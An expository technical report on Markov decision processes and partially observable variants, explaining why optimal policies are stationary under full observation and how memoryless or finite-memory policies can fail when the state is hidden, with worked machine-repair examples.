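# Why optimal policies under partial observation may have no finite representation

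## Decision processes, policies and memory

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Each decision earns a reward and changes the situation the agent faces next, so the agent has to weigh the immediate reward against the situation that follows. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s, and economists, ecologists and computer scientists have since adopted it. In its basic form, the agent sees the exact situation before it acts. A partially observable Markov decision process covers cases where the agent has incomplete or unreliable information, such as a doctor who has only symptoms to go on or a robot that may mistake a corridor for a corner.

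An agent that sees the full state can act optimally from a fixed table that lists one action for each state. When it sees only clues about the state, it may do better by remembering them, and in some problems no finite memory is enough to act optimally.

### The fully observable process

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a fully observable Markov decision process (MDP) by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that the process moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function R(s, a) gives the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. The model also has a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

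A machine is either good or worn. At the start of each period, its operator either runs it as is or repairs it first. The numbers come from *Machine Repair Example*, a Georgia Tech programming exercise. A repair costs 1, and running a worn machine costs 2. A machine that starts the period good, or has just been repaired, wears out during the period with probability 1/3. Treating costs as negative rewards gives the following model.

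| State | Action | Reward | Next state good | Next state worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | run | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| worn | run | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| good | repair | −1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| worn | repair | −1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The word "Markov" refers to an assumption about this table. Once the current state and action are fixed, nothing further back in the past alters the odds of what comes next. In symbols, with sₜ and aₜ for the state and action at step t,

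P(sₜ₊₁ | s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The same holds for the expected reward. A good machine has a one-in-three chance of wearing out whether its last repair was yesterday or fifty periods ago. A real machine's age may matter, in which case the modeller has to include it in the state, because Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, define a state as containing all the relevant information available at the moment of decision. They also caution that the Markov property constrains only how the world responds to actions. An agent may still base its choices on the distant past, and the resulting sequence of states need not be Markovian.

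### Observations in place of states

A partially observable process (POMDP) has the same states, actions, transitions and rewards as a fully observable one, but the agent does not see the state. After each action it receives an observation from a finite set, with probabilities that depend on the action and the resulting state. In Georgia Tech's exercise, an inspection at the end of each period reports "good" or "bad" and is wrong a quarter of the time. The operator also does not learn the cost of running a worn machine as it arises, because that would reveal the state.

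Definitions differ in how they treat observations. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, define the observation as a deterministic function of the state. This makes little difference, because a modeller can move the noise into the state and the model grows only polynomially. For example, "worn machine with a misleading reading" becomes a state of its own.

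If the observation identifies the state exactly, the process is an MDP, so MDPs are special cases of POMDPs. At the other extreme is the blind process, in which the agent gets the same observation whatever happens and so learns nothing from its observations. In the machine example, the operator could run or repair the machine but would never get an inspection report. Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2019), in *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives*, point out that a deterministic plan for a blind process is an infinite sequence of actions, which the agent could write down before it starts.

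Between the extremes, the latest observation, unlike the current state, is not enough to determine the odds of what happens next. Suppose the machine starts good, the operator runs it for two periods, and the second inspection reports "bad". If the first inspection reported "good", the machine is still good with probability 0.31. If the first also reported "bad", the probability is 0.11. The latest observation is the same in both cases, but the odds for the next period differ, so an agent that looks only at that observation ignores information it could use.

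What it could use is its history, everything it has seen and done so far:

hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where oₜ is the observation at step t. Some definitions, including that of Lusena and colleagues, keep only the observations. For an agent that never randomises this comes to the same thing, since it can work out its own past actions from its plan and the observations it received. Histories multiply quickly. With two actions and two possible readings there are 2 × 4ᵗ of them at step t, which is more than two million by step ten.

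### What a policy is worth

A policy is a rule that tells the agent which action to take, or with what probability to take each action, given what it knows. Its value is the expected discounted reward it brings in,

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where π stands for the policy, rₜ for the reward at step t, and the expectation runs over all the chance events in the process and in the policy. Since γ is below 1, the sum stays finite even though it never ends. If no single reward exceeds M in size, then no value exceeds M/(1 − γ).

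Let γ = 0.9, and suppose the operator can see the state and repairs the machine exactly when it is worn. Running a good machine and repairing a worn one lead to the same odds for the next period, so the value from "worn" is the value from "good" less the cost of one repair. If V is the value from "good", then V = 0.9 × (V − 1/3), so V = −3 and the value from "worn" is −4. An operator who never repairs gets −15 from a good machine and −20 from a worn one, and −20 is the lowest value the bound M/(1 − γ) allows.

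Discounting can reflect the fact that a payment next year is worth less than the same payment today. The discount factor γ can also represent the chance that the process continues, an interpretation given by both Kaelbling and colleagues and Puterman and Chan. If the process ends with probability 1 − γ after every step, the expected undiscounted reward up to that random end equals the discounted value. A discount factor of 0.9 therefore describes an agent that cares equally about all its rewards but faces a one-in-ten chance that the process will end after each period.

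In a finite-horizon problem, the agent instead collects rewards for a fixed number of steps H, with or without discounting, and the best action can depend on how many steps remain. If running a worn machine cost only 0.9 per period, an operator with many periods left would still repair it, because the wear would otherwise persist. In the last period, the operator would save 0.1 by letting it run. In an infinite-horizon problem with discounting, the expected time remaining is always the same, so the agent has no such reason to change its plan.

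Up to a fixed horizon there are only finitely many histories, so every deterministic policy can be written as a finite table, however large. A policy can lack such a table only when the horizon is infinite. The rest of this report deals mainly with the infinite-horizon discounted problem.

The optimal value V* is the supremum of V(π) over all policies, including those that use the whole history. A policy is optimal if its value equals V*. Every finite discounted process has an optimal policy, although Sinha and Mahajan (2024) remark in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* that the existence of one is not immediately obvious. For many purposes an ε-optimal policy, whose value is at least V* − ε, is good enough.

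### The ladder of policies

Puterman and Chan classify policies by the information they use and by whether they choose actions deterministically or randomly. For a partially observable process, this information has three levels.

A memoryless policy chooses each action using only the current observation. For example, a thermostat switches the heating on when the temperature is below a set value, regardless of earlier temperatures. In a fully observable process, the current observation is the state, so a deterministic memoryless policy is a list with one action per state.

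A time-dependent policy chooses each action based on the current observation and the number of steps taken so far. For example, a baker might halve the price of any bread still on the shelf after five o'clock, so the same loaf costs twice as much at noon.

A history-dependent policy may use everything in hₜ. For example, a doctor follows such a policy when prescribing a second drug because the patient's chart shows that the first one failed. Neither today's symptoms nor the date would have been enough to choose the second drug.

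Each of these kinds of policy can be deterministic or randomised. A thermostat is deterministic. A walker lost among identical corridors who tosses a coin at every junction follows a randomised memoryless policy. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) covers all these cases by defining a policy as a map from each history to a probability distribution over actions. A policy is deterministic if every one of those distributions puts all its weight on a single action.

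A stationary policy applies the same rule at every step to its input, which may be a state, an observation or a summary of the history. Policies with different amounts of memory can therefore be stationary, but Lusena and colleagues use the word only for memoryless policies, which can confuse readers who move between papers.

Each class contains the one before it. A memoryless policy is a time-dependent policy that uses the same rule at every step, and a time-dependent policy is a history-dependent one, since the length of the history gives the time. A deterministic policy is a randomised one whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. Moving to a larger class therefore never lowers the best achievable value.

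Memory does not always improve a policy. In Georgia Tech's three-period exercise, the optimal policy is to run the machine after a "good" report and repair it after a "bad" one, which requires no memory. According to the exercise, the answer becomes less simple if inspections are less reliable or wear is rarer.

For the blind machine, by contrast, letting the policy depend on time does improve its value. The operator gets the same observation every period, so a deterministic memoryless policy must repeat one action forever. Starting from a good machine with γ = 0.9, always running gives −15 and always repairing gives −10. An operator who can count periods does better by running the machine for two periods and then alternating between repair and running. This gives about −7.4, and no other sequence of actions does better. Letting the policy depend on the full history brings no further improvement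 here, because the only history in a blind process is the agent's own actions, and under a deterministic policy the time already determines those.

Randomising can improve on the best deterministic policy only when policies are memoryless. It adds no value for history-dependent policies, and Sinha and Mahajan sketch the reason. A theorem of the game theorist Harold Kuhn shows that an agent that remembers everything and randomises at each step behaves just like one that picks a deterministic policy at random at the start and then follows it. The value of doing this is an average of the values of the deterministic policies it could pick, and at least one of those must be as good as the average. Sinha and Mahajan prove by a different route that randomising adds no value for time-dependent policies either.

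A policy's place on the ladder does not by itself determine how much storage it needs. A deterministic memoryless policy always fits in a finite table. A time-dependent policy over an infinite horizon is written as an infinite list, but the schedule for the blind machine needs only three memory states, which prescribe run, run and repair in turn, with the third leading back to the second. A finite-state controller is a device of this kind, with finitely many memory states that it updates as observations come in. A history-dependent policy may also fit into one if the agent can forget most of the past without harm, but the definition does not guarantee this.

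For any given process, we can then ask how general a class of policies must be to contain an optimal one, and whether a machine with finitely many memory states can carry out that policy.

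## Why a finite, fully observable process has a stationary optimal policy

In a finite, fully observable process with discounted rewards, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal. Such a policy is a table with one action per state, and the same table is optimal from every starting state. With |S| states and |A| actions there are at most |A|^|S| such tables, so an agent could in principle find the best one by trying them all. Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, credited the solution of the discounted problem to a book by Ronald Howard, and several proofs have appeared since.

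The textbook chapter *Markov Decision Problems* gives the intuition. Suppose a policy behaves differently after two histories that end in the same state. By the Markov property, the agent faces the same problem after both, so one of the two continuations is at least as good as the other, and the agent can use it in both cases without loss. Doing this for all histories should leave a policy that depends only on the state, but there are infinitely many histories, so the argument needs some care with limits. A cleaner proof first discards everything in the history except the current state and the time, and then discards the time.

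The example is again a machine, but its repair now takes a whole period. A good machine earns 10 per period and wears out with probability 0.2. A worn machine earns 4 and stays worn until it is repaired. A repair costs 5, earns nothing that period, and leaves the machine good for the next. The operator sees the state, and γ = 0.9.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state good | Next state worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
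| good | run | 10 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| worn | run | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| good | repair | −5 | 1 | 0 |
| worn | repair | −5 | 1 | 0 |

### From the whole history to the state and the time

Derman and Strauch (1966), in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, proved that for any history-dependent policy and starting state, there is a policy using only the current state and the time that gives each state and action the same probability at each individual step. They call such policies "memoryless", a word others use only for policies that also ignore the time.

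Take any policy π, however much of the history it uses, and fix the starting state. Let π′ be the time-dependent policy that takes action a in state s at step t with probability

π′ₜ(a | s) = P_π(aₜ = a | sₜ = s).

π may reach s at step t by many histories and act differently after each, and π′ averages π's action probabilities over those histories. If π never reaches s at step t, π′ may do anything there. The claim is that, for every s, a and t, both policies give the same probability of being in state s and taking action a at step t.

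At step 0 this holds by definition, since both policies start in the same state. Suppose it holds at step t. By the Markov property, the probability of being in state s′ one step later is

P(sₜ₊₁ = s′) = Σ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) T(s, a, s′),

where the sum runs over all s and a. The earlier history has dropped out. Every term on the right is the same for π and π′, so the left side is the same too. And once the process is in s′, π′ takes each action exactly as often as π does on average in s′ at that step, so the claim holds at step t + 1. The expected reward at step t is Σ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) R(s, a), which therefore agrees at every step, and V(π′) = V(π).

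An operator who lets a newly worn machine run for one more period before repairing it must remember how long the machine has been worn. A machine that starts out good has a 0.36 chance of being worn at step 2. This combines a 0.20 chance that it was already worn at step 1, in which case the operator repairs it, and a 0.16 chance that it has just worn out, in which case the operator runs it. Although the operator's policy is deterministic, its time-dependent copy must randomize, repairing a worn machine with probability 0.20/0.36, or 5/9, at step 2 and about 0.47 at step 4.

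The copy matches the original's state and action probabilities at each step, but not its probabilities over sequences of steps. It sometimes repairs a machine that has just worn out, which the original operator never does, and it sometimes leaves a machine worn for three periods in a row. Expected total reward is the same for both because it is a sum over individual steps, but other objectives can differ.

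### Where the proof uses the agent's sight of the state

The proof uses full observability only in the definition of π′, which conditions on sₜ. An agent can follow π′ only if it knows sₜ when it acts.

This construction can fail for a hidden state if the copy conditions on the observation instead. Suppose the operator can see the machine at step 1 but not at step 2, and repairs it at step 2 if it was worn at step 1. The operator then repairs a worn machine at step 2 with probability 0.20 and never repairs a good one. A copy that depends only on the time and the blank observation at step 2 must repair with probability 0.20 whatever the state. It therefore repairs a worn machine with probability 0.072 and a good one with probability 0.128. At step 3 the machine is good with probability 0.71 under the original policy and 0.61 under the copy.

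The induction fails under partial observation because the history affects the action and also carries information about the hidden state. Given the observation alone, the original policy's action and the hidden state are correlated, and a policy that depends only on the observation removes that correlation. When the observation is the state, conditioning on it fixes the state, so the correlation cannot arise.

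### From the time to a single table

Discounting is what allows the agent to ignore the time as well and use the same table throughout. After one step, the agent faces the same infinite problem as before, from a new state and with every later reward multiplied by γ. If W(s) is the best value from state s, it should then satisfy the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

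W(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) W(s′)],

with the sum over next states s′. It is easiest to study as an operator. For any list V of numbers, one per state, let BV be the list that comes out of the right-hand side when V stands in for W. A solution of the equation is a list that B leaves unchanged.

Measure the distance between two lists U and V by their largest difference in any state, ‖U − V‖. For a fixed state and action, the brackets computed from U and from V have the same reward, and their remaining parts differ by γ times a weighted average of the differences U(s′) − V(s′). So the brackets differ by at most γ‖U − V‖. Taking the maximum over actions cannot widen the gap, because the largest entries of two lists never differ by more than the largest difference between matching entries. Hence

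‖BU − BV‖ ≤ γ‖U − V‖.

An operator that shrinks all distances by a factor below 1 is called a contraction, and it has exactly one fixed point. It cannot have two, because applying it would bring them closer together, but fixed points do not move. When B is applied repeatedly to any list, the distance between successive lists shrinks at least as fast as the powers of γ, so the lists converge, and their limit, W, is a fixed point.

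Now let π* be the table that picks, in each state, an action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation. There are finitely many actions, so such an action exists. Whatever the agent does at step t, for whatever reason, the definition of a maximum gives

R(sₜ, aₜ) + γ E[W(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ, aₜ] ≤ W(sₜ),

with equality if aₜ is the action in the table. Multiply by γᵗ, take expectations and add up the first n steps. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves

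E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁] ≤ W(s₀) − γⁿ E[W(sₙ)].

W is bounded, so the last term vanishes as n grows. Therefore no policy has a value above W(s₀), and π* achieves that value. This argument also relies on full observability, because the maximum is taken separately in each state and the agent must know its state to choose the maximizing action.

The inequality holds whatever the agent bases aₜ on, including the distant past, so this half of the proof already covers history-dependent policies. *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (Light, 2024) proves the theorem without going through time-dependent policies. The result of Derman and Strauch is still useful because it needs no discounting and applies to every goal that depends only on the probabilities of state-action pairs at each step.

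With discounting, any policy can even be copied by a stationary one. In *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) count the expected visits to each state and action, weighting a visit at step t by γᵗ. In each state, the copy chooses each action with probability equal to its share of the state's weighted visits. They prove that the copy has the same discounted visits as the original policy, and so the same value. For the operator who waits a period before repairing, the copy repairs a worn machine with probability 9/19 at every step. Both policies are worth about 73.8 starting from a good machine. The copy is random, but the Bellman argument shows that some deterministic stationary policy does at least as well.

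### The machine worked through

Two states and two actions give four tables. For the one that repairs exactly when the machine is worn, write G and F for the values from good and worn. Then

G = 10 + 0.9 × (0.8G + 0.2F) and F = −5 + 0.9G.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.118G = 9.1, so G ≈ 77.1 and F ≈ 64.4. If the operator never repairs, a worn machine is worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 and a good one 17.2/0.28 ≈ 61.4.

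| In state good | In state worn | Value from good | Value from worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| run | repair | 77.1 | 64.4 |
| run | run | 61.4 | 40 |
| repair | run | −50 | 40 |
| repair | repair | −50 | −50 |

The operator can use the Bellman equation to confirm that the best table is optimal without using the other three rows. With G and F as above, running a worn machine for one period and then returning to the table gives 4 + 0.9 × 64.4 ≈ 62.0, less than 64.4. Repairing a good machine once gives 64.4, less than 77.1. Changing the action once in either state doesn't increase the value, so the table satisfies the equation and is optimal among all policies, including those that use the full history. The never-repair table fails the same test because repairing once from the worn state and then following that table gives −5 + 0.9 × 61.4 ≈ 50.3, more than the 40 from never repairing.

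Randomising between two actions is harmless only when both are optimal. At a repair cost of about 15.3, repairing a worn machine and running it would be equally good, so the operator could choose between them at random.

Trying every table soon becomes impractical, because 20 states with two actions already give more than a million tables. Applying B repeatedly takes less computation. Starting from zero, the error after n rounds is at most 77.1 × 0.9ⁿ here, or about 0.002 after 100 rounds. *Markov Decision Problems* also poses the search as a linear programme that minimises the sum of V(s) over all states, subject to V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′)V(s′) for every state and action. The solution is the list of optimal values.

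### Why a finite horizon brings time back

Over a fixed number of steps, the best action in a state can depend on how many steps remain. Let Wₙ(s) be the best value from state s with n steps left, so that W₀ = 0 and Wₙ = BWₙ₋₁. With n steps left, the agent takes the action that attains the maximum when B is applied to Wₙ₋₁, so computing W₁, W₂, and so on shows exactly where the best action changes.

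| Steps left | Good: run | Worn: run | Worn: repair | Better when worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | −5 | run |
| 2 | 17.92 | 7.60 | 4 | run |
| 3 | 24.27 | 10.84 | 11.13 | repair |
| 4 | 29.48 | 14.02 | 16.84 | repair |

Repairing a worn machine gives up 9 now, the 4 it would have earned and the 5 for the repair, but makes the machine good instead of worn at the next step. Repair is better when 0.9 times the gap between the values of a good and a worn machine at that next step exceeds 9, so the gap must be above 10. The gap is 6 with one step left and 10.32 with two, so the operator starts repairing only when three steps are left. With three or more steps left, the gap stays between 12.6 and 13.2, so repair remains the better action however long the horizon. Without discounting, the numbers change but the threshold is still three steps.

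*Markov Decision Problems* contains a clearer example. In one state, an agent can collect 5 and stay, or collect 10 and move permanently to a state where the reward is 2 per step. Over T steps, the best plan is to collect 5 at every step until the last and then collect 10, for an average of 5 + 5/T. With T = 10, that is 5.5 per step, compared with 5 for always staying and 2.8 for leaving immediately.

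With a finite horizon, the agent needs only one table for each number of steps left, or equivalently one table for a process whose states include the number of steps left. With an infinite horizon, including it would produce infinitely many states, but discounting makes this unnecessary.

### When rewards are not discounted

As γ approaches 1, the contraction weakens, and at γ = 1 B may not shrink distances at all. The total reward usually diverges too, so the natural goal is the long-run average reward per step. Blackwell treated this case as the limit of the discounted one, and the conclusion still holds. In every finite process, a single deterministic table is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. Such a policy is now called Blackwell-optimal.

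The proof shows why finiteness matters. For a fixed table, let P be the matrix of transition probabilities it produces and R its list of rewards. Its values satisfy V = R + γPV, so V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. By Cramer's rule for inverting a matrix, each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. For the table that repairs worn machines, the value from the good state is

(10 − γ) / ((1 − γ)(1 + 0.2γ)).

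Two such ratios are either equal everywhere or cross at finitely many points. Because there are finitely many tables, there are finitely many crossings in all, and the ranking of the tables stays fixed after the last one. In the machine example, only one crossing changes the optimal policy, at γ = 15/22 ≈ 0.68. Below this value the operator should never repair the machine, and above it the operator should repair the machine whenever it is worn.

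A Blackwell-optimal table also maximises the average reward. Repairing when worn earns 7.5 per period in the long run, compared with 4 for never repairing. *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges* (2026) recalls that the table is also close to optimal over finite horizons, since its shortfall against the best N-step plan stays bounded however large N is. The machine's operator, following the table, wrongly repairs in the last two steps but never loses more than 9 in total against the best plan.

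The discount factor γ may have to be very close to 1, however. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, report that in some processes with n states, 1/(1 − γ) must be on the order of 2^(n/3) before the discounted optimum is sure to be Blackwell-optimal. An agent that wants the best long-run average therefore cannot choose γ = 0.99 and trust the resulting table. The argument also requires the agent to see the state, since *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* gives an example with no Blackwell-optimal policy.

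### Infinitely many states or actions

The contraction proof relies on bounded rewards, a discount factor below 1 and the existence of a maximising action, but not on the number of states. With countably many states and finitely many actions in each, a deterministic stationary policy is therefore still optimal, as long as rewards are bounded. However, the policy may need a separate table entry for each of infinitely many states, so being stationary does not guarantee that it has a finite description.

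With a continuum of states, even the Bellman equation may not make sense. Light repeats an example in which states and actions are numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent earns 1 when the pair of state and action falls in a certain set and 0 otherwise. That set is Borel, but the set of states from which the agent can earn 1 is not, so applying B once gives a function outside the class that the proof relies on. The theorem holds again if the rewards and transitions are continuous and the set of actions is compact.

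Without discounting, stationary policies can fail outright on countably many states. Blackwell published an example in 1967, which Peerzada (2024), in *Positive Dynamic Programming*, reviews. An agent stands at position n on an endless line. It can stop and collect 2ⁿ − 1, or wait, in which case it moves to position n + 1 with probability ½ and otherwise loses everything. Waiting k times before stopping is worth

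(2ⁿ⁺ᵏ − 1)/2ᵏ = 2ⁿ − 2⁻ᵏ,

so the supremum is 2ⁿ and no policy attains it. A time-dependent policy that waits k steps and then stops falls short by 2⁻ᵏ, wherever it starts. A deterministic stationary policy has to decide by position alone. If it never stops it earns nothing, and if it stops at some position n it falls short by a full 1 there. Counting the steps brings the agent as close to the supremum as it likes from every position at once, and the position by itself does not.

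Discounting removes the difficulty in this case. If the payment arrives in one sum and γ = 0.9, the value of waiting at position n is 0.45 times the value of position n + 1, and the optimal policy is to wait at positions 1 and 2 and stop from position 3 on. With average reward and countably many states, however, an optimal policy need not exist, as *Countable state Markovian decision processes under the Doeblin conditions* notes, crediting Derman.

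A process with finitely many states but infinitely many actions may have no best action. Hordijk (1975), in *Convergent Dynamic Programming*, studied undiscounted problems in which the total reward is finite under every policy. He proved that a stationary policy is optimal when states and actions are both finite, then gave a three-state counterexample with a continuum of actions. From the first state, the agent picks a probability p of moving to a state with reward 1 and a probability q, at most √p, of moving to one with reward 2. If neither happens, it tries again. The expected reward is (p + 2q)/(p + q). With q = √p, this is 1.91 at p = 0.01 and 1.99 at p = 0.0001, and it approaches 2 as p shrinks. At p = 0, however, the agent never moves and gets nothing. No policy reaches the supremum of 2, even with unlimited memory.

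### Goals other than an expected sum of rewards

Adding a constraint is the mildest departure from this setting, and it can leave no stationary policy optimal. Suppose an agent starts in a room that it may leave once and never re-enter. It earns 1 for each period inside, but its expected long-run share of time outside must be at least one half. A stationary policy either stays for ever, which breaks the constraint, or leaves with some fixed probability each period, and so ends up outside for good and averages 0. An agent that tosses a fair coin in the first period to decide whether to leave or stay for ever meets the constraint and has an expected average of ½. This policy is not stationary, because the agent has to know which period is the first. Derman and Strauch wrote their note with such constrained problems in mind. If both the reward and the constraint are discounted, randomised stationary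 policies are enough, because for any policy there is one with the same expected discounted visits to each state and action.

That copying argument fails for goals that depend on the whole sequence of events. In an example from Laroche and colleagues, a process with one state continues until the agent ends it, and the policy to be copied ends it after exactly n steps. With n = 3 and γ = 0.9, the stationary copy ends it with probability 0.21 at each step. The two policies have the same discounted visits, but the copy stops after exactly three steps only about one time in ten, so it would do worse under a reward for stopping exactly then.

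Attitudes to risk bring time back in a subtler way. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, consider an agent that maximises

(1/θ) ln E[exp(θS)],

where S is the discounted total reward. A negative θ penalises variation in S, and as θ approaches 0 the formula approaches the plain expectation. The trouble lies in what happens after one step. The remaining rewards carry a factor γ, which an expectation simply passes through. In this formula the factor shrinks θ to γθ. The agent faces a slightly different problem at every step, with less and less aversion to risk, and its optimal policy generally depends on time.

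Take θ = −1, γ = 0.9 and a single state in which the agent chooses each period between a sure 1 and a fair coin toss for 2.5 or nothing. The toss has the higher mean, but its risk-adjusted value is only 0.61 at the start, rising to 0.99 at step 10 and 1.01 at step 11. The optimal policy therefore takes the sure 1 through step 10 and the toss from then on. This policy needs more than one fixed table of actions, but its description is still finite. Pitera and Stettner recall an earlier general result of the same form, that under a mixing condition an optimal policy settles on one fixed table after finitely many steps.

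When the goal is to reach an exact total, an optimal policy can lack any finite description. Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026), adapting a 2013 construction by Chatterjee, Forejt and Wojtczak, describe a process with one state and two actions, which give rewards of 0 and 1. The agent maximises the probability that its discounted sum of rewards is exactly 3/2, with a discount factor of 2/3. The process is fully observable, and any randomness comes from the agent's own choices.

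The agent can keep track of what it still needs. Let zₜ be the discounted sum that the payments from step t onwards must have, so z₀ = 3/2. If the payment at step t is dₜ, then

zₜ₊₁ = (3/2)(zₜ − dₜ).

Future payments are worth between 0 and 1/(1 − 2/3) = 3, so zₜ must stay in that range. The agent can always keep it there by taking the 1 when zₜ is at least 1 and the 0 otherwise. At step t the total falls short of 3/2 by (2/3)ᵗzₜ, which tends to zero, so the full sum is exactly 3/2. The actions begin 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, and this policy succeeds with probability 1.

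The remainders zₜ are 3/2, 3/4, 9/8, 3/16, 9/32 and so on. Each is an odd number over a power of 2. Subtracting 0 or 1 leaves the numerator odd, and multiplying by 3/2 keeps it odd and doubles the denominator, so no remainder ever recurs. The same holds for any other sequence of actions that hits the target.

A deterministic finite-state controller cannot produce such a sequence. Because it observes only one state and has finitely many memory states, it must return to an earlier memory state, and from there it repeats the same block of rewards forever. The resulting sequence has only finitely many different remainders. Randomising does not help, because Bertrand and colleagues prove that when a finite Markov chain generates the rewards, sequences that hit a target with infinitely many different remainders have probability zero. Every finite controller therefore succeeds with probability 0.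 A controller that plays the first nine actions above and then takes 0 forever ends up with 1.483, but it scores no better than one that never collects anything, because coming close to the target does not count.

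## What a policy without memory loses when the state is hidden

When an agent sees the state and discounts its rewards, it can act optimally by fixing one action for each state. When it sees only observations, fixing one action for each observation can do almost as badly as the worst possible policy. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows this with a two-state process.

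### Two states that look alike

The agent gets the same observation in both states. In each state, one action earns R and moves the process to the other state, while the other action loses R and leaves the process where it is. The states differ only in which action earns R.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | R | 2 |
| 1 | B | −R | 1 |
| 2 | A | −R | 2 |
| 2 | B | R | 1 |

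Let R = 1 and γ = 0.9, and let the process start in each state with probability ½. An agent that sees the state earns 1 at every step, so its discounted return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

An agent that alternates A and B, starting with A, does nearly as well. If the process starts in state 1, every action is correct and the agent gets 10. If it starts in state 2, the first A loses 1 and leaves the process in state 2, but every later action is correct, so the total is −1 + 9 = 8. The average over the two starting states is 9. No policy can do better without seeing the starting state, because either action has an expected reward of 0 at the first step and no later reward exceeds 1.

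A deterministic memoryless policy must repeat one action forever. If the agent always plays A, the process is in state 2 from the second step on, and the agent loses 1 at each of those steps. The value is 1 − 9 = −8 from state 1 and −10 from state 2, an average of −9. Always playing B gives the same average.

Now let the agent toss a possibly biased coin at every step and play A with probability p. The table has a convenient feature here. After A the process is always in state 2, and after B it is always in state 1, wherever it was before. So from the second step on, the agent earns 1 if its action differs from its previous one and loses 1 if it repeats itself. A memoryless agent draws each action independently from the same distribution, so two successive actions differ with probability 2p(1 − p) and match with probability p² + (1 − p)². The expected reward is

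2p(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² = −(2p − 1)².

The first step contributes 0 on average, and the later steps have a total weight of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, so the value is −9(2p − 1)². Its maximum is 0, reached only at p = ½, so the best randomised memoryless policy flips a fair coin at each step.

| Policy | Value | With R = 1 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose by the state | R/(1 − γ) | 10 |
| Alternate A and B | γR/(1 − γ) | 9 |
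| Toss a fair coin at every step | 0 | 0 |
| Always play the same action | −γR/(1 − γ) | −9 |

Singh and colleagues use this process to show four facts, each involving a gap that can be arbitrarily large. When the agent cannot tell just two states apart, a deterministic memoryless policy can do worse than is possible with full observation by any amount. The best randomised memoryless policy can beat the best deterministic one by any amount, and it can also fall short of full observation by any amount. The optimal policy may also have to change over time, since alternating between the two actions is worth at least −R + γR/(1 − γ) from any starting state, which is positive when γ is above ½.

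The claim that the loss can be "any amount" is weaker than it sounds, because raising R scales every value in the process and so would enlarge any nonzero gap. The ratios between values are more informative. The deterministic memoryless policy gets −γ times the full-observation value, and the lowest possible value is −1 times it. With γ close to 1, an agent that repeats one action does almost as badly as one that sees the state and always picks the worse action. Researchers had hoped that learning methods built for fully observable processes would get only slightly worse as observations became slightly less informative, but the example shows that this does not hold in general.

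The loss does not depend on the agent being permanently trapped, as it is in state 2 if it always plays A. Singh and colleagues give each trapped state a small probability of escape, and if that probability is small enough, the values hardly change.

The best memoryless policy can depend on the starting state, whereas under full observation one table is optimal from every state. If the agent knows that the process starts in state 1, the first step is worth 2p − 1 instead of 0, and the best coin plays A with probability 0.528, for a value of about 0.03. From state 2 the best coin plays A with probability 0.472, so no single memoryless policy is best from both. Singh and colleagues prove the same point with a four-state process in which two states that look alike require opposite actions. They conclude that discounted reward is an awkward measure for memoryless policies and recommend the long-run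 average, which does not depend on the starting state in the processes they consider. Fixing a starting distribution also lets us rank memoryless policies, but the best one then depends on that distribution.

### The step of the proof that fails

Under full observation, a stationary policy can match any other policy's discounted visits to each state and action. The alternating policy always plays A in state 1. In state 2 it plays B, except on the first step if the process starts there, and that mistake makes up 9.5% of its discounted visits to state 2. The matching stationary policy therefore plays A in state 1 and plays B with probability 0.905 in state 2. An agent that could observe the state and follow this policy would get 9, the same value as alternating.

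Both states give the same observation, so an agent without memory must use one probability of playing A in both. The closest it can come to the alternating policy is to pool the visits to the two states and play A with probability 0.526. This policy plays A as often overall as the alternating policy, but it does not match the action to the state, and its value is −0.02.

The same obstacle can be written as a constraint. Let x(s, a) be the discounted visits to state s with action a. With full observation, the agent can choose the split between A and B separately in each state, and the optimum is the solution of a linear programme. When states 1 and 2 look alike, a memoryless policy must split its visits in the same proportion in both, so that

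x(1, A) · x(2, B) = x(1, B) · x(2, A).

For the good plan, the left side of the constraint is about 22.6 and the right side is 0. The constraint multiplies unknowns together, so the problem is no longer a linear programme. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) restates the known result that finding the best memoryless policy is computationally hard, with or without randomising.

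The Bellman half of the proof also fails, because it requires A in state 1 and B in state 2, and a table with one row can't specify a different action for each state.

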